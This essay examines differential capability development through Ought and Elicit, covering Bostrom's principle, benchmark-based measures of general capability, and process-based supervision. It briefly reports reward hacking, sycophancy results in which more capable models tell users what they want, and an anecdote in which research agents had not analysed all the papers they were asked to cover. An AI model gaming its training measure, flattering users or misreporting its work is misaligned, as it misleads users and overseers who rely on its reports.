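# Building AI tools for complex reasoning without speeding up general AI capabilities

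## Speeding up some technologies more than others

Elicit is an AI research assistant that uses language models to find academic papers on a question, extract details from them and summarise their findings. Ought, a small nonprofit lab in San Francisco, built it. Ought's staff wanted AI to help people reason well. They also worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because they thought that very powerful AI pursuing the wrong goal could be disastrous. These aims can conflict, so a lab like Ought has to ask whether its tool also speeds up the development of the AI it worries about. Software that reads papers for a cancer biologist can also read them for a machine learning engineer, and a method that makes a language model better at weighing evidence may make it better at many other things. When Elicit announced its seed funding as a company in 2023,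 it listed OpenAI, a leading developer of language models, among the places where its users worked.

One approach is to choose projects so that a wanted AI ability advances more, or earlier, than general capability. This is called differential capability development. General capability is ability across most of the tasks people give a model, including building better AI. Ought wanted to advance reasoning support, meaning help with tasks that depend on evidence, arguments, plans and decisions, such as reviewing literature or forecasting. Differential capability development comes from an older proposal about technology as a whole.

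### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks*, a survey of catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called the proposal to speed up some technologies more than others differential technological development. He proposed it because he thought that a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential probably can't be prevented. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity.

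People can still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and possibly in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can acquire offensive systems. In biotechnology, governments and funders should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they can. On this account, a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security unless a country judged to be responsible makes it first.

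In the 2002 text, Bostrom accepted temporary limits backed by force in extreme cases, such as the spread of machines that could build dangerous replicators. He also noted that how much "we" can affect the pace of technology depends on who "we" are. A coalition of states can hold a technology back, but a lab of ten people controls little beyond its own output, so it can apply the principle only by speeding up beneficial technologies.

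Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A passage reproduced in the essay *Differential technological development* says that it matters when a technology is developed, "by whom, and in what context", and that funders can influence these circumstances by turning money on or off. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives the later form of the principle: slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower existential risk from nature or other technologies. The map combines this principle with the premise that developing superintelligent machines poses an existential risk, and concludes that their development should be slowed.

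### Whether AI should come sooner or later

In 2002 Bostrom had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same principle, listing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) among the technologies to promote. Bostrom granted that superintelligence had dangers but thought humanity would have to face them eventually, and that developing it early would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would make progress in nanotechnology much faster, shortening the time between the first harmful replicators and an adequate defence. Bostrom thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Deciding which technologies to promote under this principle therefore takes a judgement about AI, and people disagree about it.

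People who want general AI capabilities to advance more slowly mostly worry that society will be unprepared. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, first written in 2013, Brian Tomasik warned that fast development may produce extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society has worked out how to use them well. Tomasik also wanted to make the race between AI developers less intense, so that they would take fewer risks and have more time to plan. On this view, delay helps only if people use the time for work such as safety research or building institutions.

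A second worry is that more capable AI systems may be harder to control. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding results that score well on some measure, and a system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. *Elicit*, Ought's page about its product, describes this as a danger that grows as AI becomes more powerful. In a weak system, the fault may be a nuisance that a user spots at once. A stronger system can produce work that its supervisors can't easily check, and can do more with the access they have given it. A more generally capable model can also help its developers build the next one, which could leave less time to correct mistakes between generations.

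Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and now runs Elicit, asks in his Foresight Institute profile whether AI will make people "wise enough fast enough", given that their power to act is growing quickly and their ability to understand and steer that power has to keep up.

Many people do not share the aim of slower progress. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, acknowledges that there is no consensus on how seriously to take the danger of faster AI, that many people are earnestly trying to accelerate powerful technologies, and that delaying those technologies often has real downsides. If a research assistant speeds up AI in general, someone who fears fast progress will count that against it, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases may count it as a benefit. But even the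 second person can have reason to care about which technologies come first, because it may be useful to have good help with hard decisions before the most consequential decisions about AI come up, however soon they do.

### From separate technologies to abilities of one technology

Bostrom's examples mostly involve technologies that a funder can tell apart. Vaccines and biological weapons draw on some of the same biology, but they are different products, usually made by different people. Telling technologies apart is harder within AI, because the same model may help a doctor, a programmer and a fraudster.

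Forethought narrows the principle to differential AI development, which is differential technological development applied to AI alone. One part of this concerns the underlying technology. A funder might back a way of building AI systems that looks safer, such as one that lets people inspect how the systems work. Another part, differential application development, takes the underlying technology more or less as given and speeds up particular beneficial uses of it, and Forethought has proposals for which uses to choose. Forethought concedes that the line between the two parts is blurry, because developers sometimes build the next generation of AI on an application from the current one.

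Ought narrowed the idea differently. Its page on Elicit uses "differential capabilities" to mean learning how to make machine learning useful on open-ended questions, including those whose outcomes are hard to measure. The aim is to advance an ability that might show up in many products, which makes it more ambitious and harder to contain. A company can choose to sell a literature review tool and no coding tool, but it has less control over whether a technique that improves a model's literature reviews will also improve its code.

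### How a language model becomes a product

Whether an improvement spreads depends partly on the stage of product development at which it occurs. The first stage is pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights) to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the pieces that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

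In later training, developers change the weights again using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model learns at this stage to act as an assistant, work through long problems and use tools.

The remaining stages don't have to change the model's weights. Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has, through prompting or light further training. For example, asking for a trial's sample size and the sentence that reports it may get a more reliable answer than asking for a summary. Scaffolding is software around the model that changes what it can do without retraining it, such as a search engine that supplies papers, a program that splits a task into steps and passes each result to the next step, or a check on each output. The last stage is the user interface,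 which in a research assistant might be a table with a row for each paper and a link from each entry to the passage that supports it.

Elicit has worked mainly at these later stages. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller contrasted the company's approach with training a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, "to do more stuff". Elicit built scaffolding to put powerful models to good use, though it also ran some smaller models based on T5, an older language model from Google. It modelled its approach on the systematic review, a structured way of summarising scientific literature. Jungwon Byun, the other co-founder, said that about five people typically spend more than a year on one. They start with perhaps 10,000 papers, narrow them to a few hundred or to 50, and extract key details from each, usually with two people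 extracting and a third reviewing. Because the steps are explicit, software can use a language model to carry them out one at a time.

Elicit now lets the model plan more of the work. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, the founders described their own small programming language. A research agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, writes a program in this language. The program calls other agents to screen papers or extract data, and applies the same procedure to every document. Stuhlmüller gave an example of the failure this is meant to prevent. The company had asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity risks of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had actually analysed. In Stuhlmüller's account, models answered that they had not done all 100.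 This was an informal test by a company with a rival product to sell, so it is poor evidence of how often such failures happen. But it does show that scaffolding can improve on a capable model by guaranteeing that certain steps will run.

An advance in pretraining improves nearly everything that developers build on the model, whereas a clearer table in Elicit helps Elicit's users. Scaffolding falls somewhere in between: a program that divides a literature review into steps may be of little use elsewhere, but a general method for dividing up work could help a coding agent just as much. Stuhlmüller thought that the model companies were moving a little in Elicit's direction, and mentioned a workflows feature that Anthropic had recently launched. This suggests that a technique useful for careful research may also appeal to the companies building general models, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic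 took the idea from Elicit.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought seems to have begun work in 2017. Its earliest tax filing in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* listing covers the year ending in February 2018, while the *Ought* entry in the nonprofit directory Cause IQ gives 2016 as the year of formation. Stuhlmüller had studied for a doctorate at MIT and done research at Stanford. He started a nonprofit because the technology for a product did not yet exist.

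Ought's early money came from people concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000 to a "new organization" that planned to study how people and machine learning systems could deliberate together. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and gave Ought another $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Part of its case for funding Ought was that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was enthusiastic about it. Christiano also gave Ought a grant and sat on its board.

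At first the lab had no AI product. Its main project, Factored Cognition, asked whether people could answer a difficult question by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who did not know the whole. In a progress report that July, Ought (2018) described two software prototypes and some informal trials by single users, but no serious experiments yet. It also acknowledged that a side project on predicting people's considered judgements had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain. In other experiments, people stood in for AI systems. One participant read a whole text, and another, who had seen less of it, evaluated the first one's work. This imitated a future in which an AI system reads far more than the person supervising it.

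Ought finished its experiments on evaluating such work at the end of 2019 and turned to software. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, a post from the lab, Elicit started as a tool for judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the chances of events such as a war. It helped forecasters turn their beliefs into probability distributions and track them over time. The founders told Latent Space that after a few months they saw that forecasters' main obstacle was a lack of research rather than probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was general enough to help with that, and at the start of 2021 the founders committed to building a product. They were reluctant to take on literature reviews, which sounded hard, but the people signing up overwhelmingly asked for them. In *Ought's theory of change*, the lab counted two things as success: much more good reasoning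 in the world, and a working AI system made of steps that people can understand.

In September 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to the new company. Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members without a conflict of interest in Elicit, decided to sell with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit returned profits.

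The new company had raised $9 million. Fifty Years, a venture fund, led the round, and the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit said it had more than 200,000 researchers as users each month. The board wrote that Elicit would share Ought's mission, and that it might be important to keep the ability to help people answer challenging questions "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time". This applies the accelerating half of Bostrom's principle to a single ability, and the announcement contains no commitment to slow anything down.

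Elicit has since gained large drug companies as paying customers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, by June 2026 it was working with seven of the top 20 life sciences companies on tasks from ranking possible drug targets to justifying a drug's price, although academics and other individuals were still its largest group of users. That autumn, Elicit claimed on its homepage to have more than 5 million researchers and a search covering 138 million papers. The number of researchers is not directly comparable with the monthly count from 2023. In the Elicit blog post *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) describe how the product progressed from automating the synthesis of evidence to offering a research agent and an interface through which other programs can use Elicit's tools.

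## What "differential" and "general capability" mean, and how to measure them

People use "differential" in three senses, and a project can meet one but fail another. In the relative sense, a project is differential if it improves the wanted ability more than general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) similarly defines differential progress in AI safety as technical work that improves a system's safety more than its other properties. In the sequencing sense, a project is differential if it makes the wanted ability arrive earlier relative to dangerous abilities. Bostrom's advice to put defences against nanotechnology in place first was differential in this sense. In the strict sense, a project is differential only if it does not advance general capability at all.

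Suppose a lab's project makes good reasoning support arrive 12 months sooner and general capability 1 month sooner (the numbers are invented). The project is differential in the relative sense because it speeds up reasoning support more than general capability. For the sequencing sense, take one dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen, and assume it also arrives 1 month sooner. Without the project, the dangerous ability would have arrived in July 2030 and the reasoning support in January 2031, six months too late to help anyone prepare. With the project, the reasoning support arrives in January 2030 and the dangerous ability in June 2030, so people have five months to use the support first. The project is therefore differential in the sequencing sense, but not in the strict sense, because it still speeds up general capability by a month.

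A project can also count as differential in the relative sense and still worsen the order in which capabilities arrive. If the tool turned out to be very useful for designing pathogens, it might bring that capability forward by 14 months, to May 2029. That would be eight months before the reasoning support arrived, even though general capability as a whole had moved forward by only a month.

We can compare gains in different abilities in months, but not reliably in test points. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A model that gains 10 points on a test of weighing evidence and 5 on a general test may not have improved more at weighing evidence, because points on that test may be easier to gain. Comparing in months, however, requires an estimate, because nobody can observe when an ability would have arrived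 without the project.

### Capabilities externalities and commercial value

Much of the vocabulary for the strict sense comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside. In 2022 they argued that safety researchers should avoid capabilities externalities, which are unintended gains in general capability caused by work done for another purpose. They had in mind safety research that also brings very powerful AI closer, and they wanted researchers to measure this effect instead of relying on intuition.

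This definition of general capability includes prediction, following clear instructions, reasoning, planning and doing research, but excludes specialised uses such as climate modelling. Much of what Ought wanted to improve therefore counts as general capability, so the more Ought succeeded, the further it would be from meeting the strict standard.

One solution is to choose a narrower goal, as Hendrycks and Woodside did with truthfulness. They split it into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right amount of confidence in them) and honesty (reporting them faithfully), and treated accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. They warned that a model made as truth-seeking as possible would be a general research bot, which people would probably use for capabilities research. This warning also applies to ambitious AI research assistants, which fit that description.

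A tool can also make AI more valuable without making it more capable. Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, disagreed about how much this distinction matters. Christiano pointed out that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of AI, so making practical systems more reliable also makes AI products more valuable. He thought the same about honesty, because companies hesitate to deploy a system that confidently makes false statements. Hendrycks accepted that safety has commercial value and that this could speed up AI a little, but he did not count it as a capabilities externality. He reserved the term for gains that carry over to many tasks, partly because researchers can measure those. Christiano complained that people in the debate seemed to use "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he found too fuzzy to support a case against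 such work.

A feature of a research assistant can often attract customers without changing the underlying language model. For example, links from each claim to its source may persuade a drug company to subscribe. If the assistant's maker pays another company to use the model, part of that subscription helps fund the next, more capable one. Benchmarks can't detect this funding effect, so a tool can look harmless on every test and still not be differential in the strict sense.

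### A capability score from benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren and colleagues examined whether popular AI safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general capability. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier and far less capable than current ones, but the method works for models of any age.

They began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For models trained to chat, it had 26 rows and 12 columns, with benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and a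 model's value on it is its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the capability score works like an overall grade. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, and for 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had only pretraining.

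In the last step they took a safety benchmark from outside the table and compared it with the capability score across the same models:

capabilities correlation = corr(capability score, safety benchmark score)

They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order in which two measures rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

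The following example uses five invented models and takes the capability score from just two benchmarks, maths and science.

| Model | Maths | Science | Capability score | Weighing evidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.12 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 48 | 78 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.35 | 52 | 61 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 0.35 | 61 | 66 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.12 | 66 | 74 |

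Maths has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's score of 20 becomes −1.5, and its 40 in science also becomes −1.5. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights are always equal, at about 0.707 each, which gives model A a capability score of −2.12. The models rank in almost the same order on the test of weighing evidence as on the capability score. Only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.90. For calibration, Σd² is 14 and the correlation is 0.30.

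Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark in that region is about as close to general capability as another capability test would be. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to it. These are some of their results for chat models, with each test scored so that higher means safer:

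| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. That tendency is a problem in a research assistant, because the answer a user wants may be wrong.

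The results were hard to predict. For example, two parts of the same social bias test came out at −37.3% and 76.8%. The higher figure was for questions that contained enough information to answer, which made them an ordinary reading test.

Two ways of scoring probabilities also gave very different results. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models. RMS calibration error, which measures only whether answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. For example, someone who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time gets 0.25, while someone who gives 90% and is right nine times out of ten gets a better score of 0.09, though both are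 perfectly calibrated. Forecasting is part of reasoning support, and forecasters often use Brier scores. If a new forecasting model beats an older one on this measure, it may only be more knowledgeable.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Suppose the developer of model C in the example trains it to judge evidence, and its score on that test rises from 52 to 64 while its maths and science scores stay the same. The table couldn't show a clearer differential gain, but the correlation across the five models only falls from 0.90 to 0.70, still far above the 40% threshold. Such a correlation describes how abilities have varied among the models that developers chose to build, so it can't rule out that somebody could train one of these abilities separately.

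Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that do everything. Differential capability development is close to hopeless in the deep world but possible in the contingent one, and perhaps necessary there, because good reasoning support won't appear as a by-product of better coding.

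A high correlation shows that a better score alone is poor evidence of differential progress, since a more capable model would probably have achieved it anyway. It also gives some reason to expect the ability to improve without special effort. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to consider leaving such problems alone and working on those that will persist in larger models. This also matters for the counterfactual effect of building reasoning support, which is the difference the work makes compared with what others would have done without it. If general models will soon weigh evidence well, the project may bring that ability forward by only a few months.

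A low correlation isn't conclusive either, because the benchmark may not measure anything well, and training a model to do well on it could still change other abilities.

A more direct test is to apply the new method to a copy of a model, then compare the copy with the original on the wanted ability and on a broad set of other tests. Ren and colleagues discuss this practice but think it has been weak as a norm, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score by any means, including a more capable model. They would prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does. That is a good argument about how a whole field will use a benchmark, but a single lab can still run the comparison to measure the effect of its own method. Experiments of this type can also test whether training in one kind of reasoning improves others.

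### How much one general factor explains

Later work has mostly confirmed that a large general factor exists. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, which is larger but has more missing scores, the first component explained about half the variance. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on which benchmarks and models researchers include and how they fill in missing scores.

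If a dataset covers models released from 2019 to 2025, nearly any test will put the old models at the bottom and the new ones at the top, so scores on different tests will correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warned that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, it still explained 77%. So even among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

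Krakauer separates two meanings of general intelligence. One is a statistical summary of how test scores vary together, and the other is a single capacity that causes them to. Psychologists have argued for a century about which describes human intelligence, and a large first component is evidence only for the summary. In language models, the cause may be size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model scale. The factor disappeared when Kearns modelled scale separately, which makes the deep world look less likely. If abilities rise together because developers build larger models, then training a model of fixed size on one ability might raise that ability alone.

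The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from the year to March 2024. It explained 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a change.

Krakauer also looked at what remained of the scores after subtracting the general factor. Competition maths and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, at 0.59, while school maths and graduate-level science were negatively correlated, at −0.80. The subtraction itself produces some of the negative correlation. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive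 correlations that remain are therefore better evidence of separate abilities than the negative ones.

Scores on some tests are barely related to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual puzzles that involved completing a grid of patterns, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, though the sample was ten models at most. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, that was positively related to scores on agentic tasks and negatively related to scores on vision and advanced maths. It called this component "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI took this as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at maths.

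Epoch AI also publishes an index that comes closer to measuring "differential" in the relative sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability exceeds difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because the data covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but includes only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't really capture what a model can do.

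Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how to compare one ability with the rest by keeping benchmark difficulties fixed and re-estimating each model's capability from a single domain's benchmarks, such as those for maths. A model with 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well in maths as a typical model with an overall score of 160. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in maths, though the maths gap was within a point for two recent models. This specialisation among one company's general models would be hard to explain if developers could only raise every ability at once.

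Epoch AI scales the results for each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The domain scores can therefore show that one company's models are unusually good at maths, but not whether maths ability across the industry has grown faster than general capability. Reasoning support has no domain score. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, covered in a later section, is an attempt to measure one part of it.

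### Four hard cases

All of these methods score a model, but people who build reasoning support often change the scaffold or tools around the model. Published scores already reflect both. Ho and colleagues note that many of the results they collected from outside sources came from different scaffolds for different models. So the answer in a particular case can depend on whether "general capability" refers to the model alone or to the model with its tools.

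A better search index for a research assistant, one that covers more papers and returns more relevant ones, can help people build the next general model if it includes machine learning papers. Tests of the current model would not detect this, because the index doesn't change the model's weights, and without the index the model would score the same on every benchmark. The index therefore looks differential even in the strict sense. An index of clinical trials carries much less risk of speeding up general AI, so the choice of content matters more than the search technology. If the company also lets general-purpose agents use the index, it in effect gives them a new source of knowledge.

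A prompt template can be just as narrow. For example, a template that asks for a trial's sample size is of little use to a programmer. Some templates have no measurable effect. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models hints about which patterns to look for in their puzzles, the average effect was not significant in any of three settings. But asking a model to work through a problem step by step began as a prompting technique, and developers now train general models to do it. A template that improves reasoning on every subject has a capabilities externality if developers of general models adopt it, even if a small lab wrote it.

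Fine-tuning a model to summarise papers changes the weights of only one copy of the model. If that copy gets better at summaries and no better at anything else, the project passes the test of holding the model constant. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own domain. Any effect on general capabilities is more likely to come from the training data or the method than from that copy. A large developer could add the same examples to the training of a general model, where they might improve how it reads and condenses any long document, including the records of its own work.

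A planner is the hardest of the four to defend. It takes a goal, breaks it into steps, assigns them and checks the results, and Hendrycks and Woodside listed planning as a general capability. An ability can be useful for most kinds of work, including AI research, even if it is statistically separate from maths and vision, as agentic tasks are on the Claudiness component. A planner could also fail in the sequencing sense, if it helped people carry out dangerous projects sooner than it helped others guard against them. A developer can reduce these effects by building a fixed procedure for one job, such as screening papers and extracting data for a systematic review, instead of a planner that accepts any goal. However, such a tool can't help with the open-ended questions that Ought most wanted to answer.

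## Ought's argument for helping with questions whose answers cannot soon be checked

Developers can score a chess program's moves as soon as the game ends, but they would have to wait decades to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Ought thought that this difference would affect which abilities AI acquired first. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the argument in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It runs roughly as follows:

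1. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results developers can score quickly and cheaply.
2. Long-range forecasting, policy, planning and alignment research give no such scores.
3. AI can still help with these tasks if people divide them into steps they understand and supervise the steps instead of the results.
4. Building tools that work this way therefore shifts AI towards good reasoning.

Ought's examples of tasks with quick feedback were keeping people engaged with videos and posts, persuading someone in a short conversation, developing new toxic molecules, and predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. It said that collecting outcome data for the slower tasks was "somewhere between expensive and impossible". If Ought was right, AI would become good at persuading people and inventing dangerous things before it could help anyone decide what to do about them. Ought wanted to change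 that order with process-based tools, so the project aimed to be differential in the sequencing sense.

### How a process-based system works

Developers train an outcome-based system end to end on how good its final results are. Ought's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without studying human games. One of its networks represents the position, a second predicts how the position will change after a move, and a third evaluates positions and suggests moves. But training adjusts all the networks together to predict rewards, so the representation of the board need not match anything a player would recognise.

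In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. People already trust some results because they understand the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, even though they had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space.

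Many systems fall between process-based and outcome-based. For example, a company could train a business adviser on the profits that followed its decisions, which would be outcome-based, or train it to imitate decisions that looked good to a careful supervisor beforehand, which would be process-based. A system in between could be trained to imitate those decisions and use predicted profits only to choose between options that the supervisor liked about equally.

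Ought illustrated the process-based approach with the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person first clarifies which kind of iron they are considering, what benefit they want, and what evidence would settle the decision. They then search for papers and check whether each study addresses the question in people similar to them, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard studies that fail any of these tests and summarise the rest. If none are left, they relax the question and search again.

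Software can divide these steps further. In a public question session in August 2022, Ought showed how it might split up the question "Was this a double-blind study?", which asks whether both the participants and the researchers were unaware of who got the treatment:

- Were the participants unaware of who got the treatment?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs of the paper mention placebos?
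      - Does this paragraph say that the study used one?
  - Could participants tell whether they had received the placebo?
- Were the researchers unaware of it too?

In the smallest steps, a model reads one paragraph and returns a level of confidence and the relevant phrases. A person can check this output in seconds, and contractors can produce many examples for training. Other steps combine the small answers into larger ones.

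Elicit's literature review pipeline had about ten such subtasks when Ought described it in April 2022. Elicit ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the user's question, even if they shared no keywords with it. It then wrote one sentence on how each abstract answered the question, picked out the randomised trials and reviews, and extracted details such as the population and the outcome measured. Another subtask looked for criticism of a study's methods in the papers that cited it. Engineers specified which tasks depended on which, and the software ran independent tasks at the same time.

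This structure lets developers repair one step without retraining everything. For example, the one-sentence answers sometimes contained claims that the abstract did not support. Ought fine-tuned GPT-3 to write these answers, which made them more relevant but at first made the problem worse. Further rounds of training on better data reduced the unsupported claims without making the answers less relevant.

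Ought acknowledged that small errors accumulate in long pipelines. If an answer depends on ten steps, each is right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% accuracy per step, the figure is about 90%. So a process-based system needs very reliable steps, or other steps that catch mistakes before they spread.

### Quick scores and slow questions

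The claim that AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to score has held up fairly well. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and programming, for example. But models also gain a lot from pretraining, which doesn't need such scores. A model trained on thousands of policy reports can draft one, even without data on which policies succeeded. A lack of outcome data therefore slows progress on such tasks but doesn't prevent it.

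Quick feedback is also a poor guide to whether an ability is dangerous. Proving theorems and fixing software bugs give quick feedback too, and long-term planning, where feedback is slow, could help someone with bad aims. Ought's examples of tasks with quick feedback are mostly abilities it would rather not advance, which makes the contrast with its preferred tasks look sharper than it is.

Some parts of the slower tasks can be checked soon. A forecaster can practise on events that will happen next month, and an alignment researcher can measure whether a method reduces dishonesty in a current model. But a good short-range forecaster may be bad at long-range forecasts, and a method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one. The usefulness of this outcome data therefore depends on how far skill on these questions carries over to the more important ones.

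Ought's demonstrations also mostly concern questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a paper reports a placebo group. Ought chose literature reviews partly because systematic reviews have an established procedure, which gave it benchmarks to compare Elicit against. That made them a sensible place to start, but good results there are only weak evidence that the same approach will work for AI policy, where nobody has agreed on the right steps.

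Even the telescope example depends partly on outcomes, because engineers trusted the plan partly on the basis of having tested components and seen similar ones work. Medical researchers likewise prefer randomised trials because they have seen less careful studies mislead them. People learn which processes to trust by observing results over a long time, and they have few results to learn from for questions about advanced AI. One reader of Ought's essay made the related objection that people had not worked out the right processes for these models to follow.

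### Whether people can divide hard problems

The third premise depends on factored cognition, or splitting problems into smaller ones, which Ought had studied since its early days. In the most ambitious version, a person with little time receives a hard problem and delegates sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can delegate smaller questions in turn. If this works, people could build a very capable system from parts that are each easy to supervise.

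Critics in the alignment field think that ordinary companies already provide strong evidence against dividing complex problems among people who each see only one part. A team of ten can design something that no member could design alone, but its members constantly explain things to one another and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. The best solution to a hardware problem may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer wanted something else, and someone who sees only the hardware would miss both. A lawyer and a business owner working together often produce a worse contract than an owner who knew the law would write alone. People have had strong financial reasons to solve these problems of dividing work for centuries, and they still find them hard.

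One of Ought's own experiments supports the critics. Participants worked on a programming puzzle one after another, and each had a few minutes to work and leave notes in a shared document. According to one participant, people spent most of their turns catching up and often repeated work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

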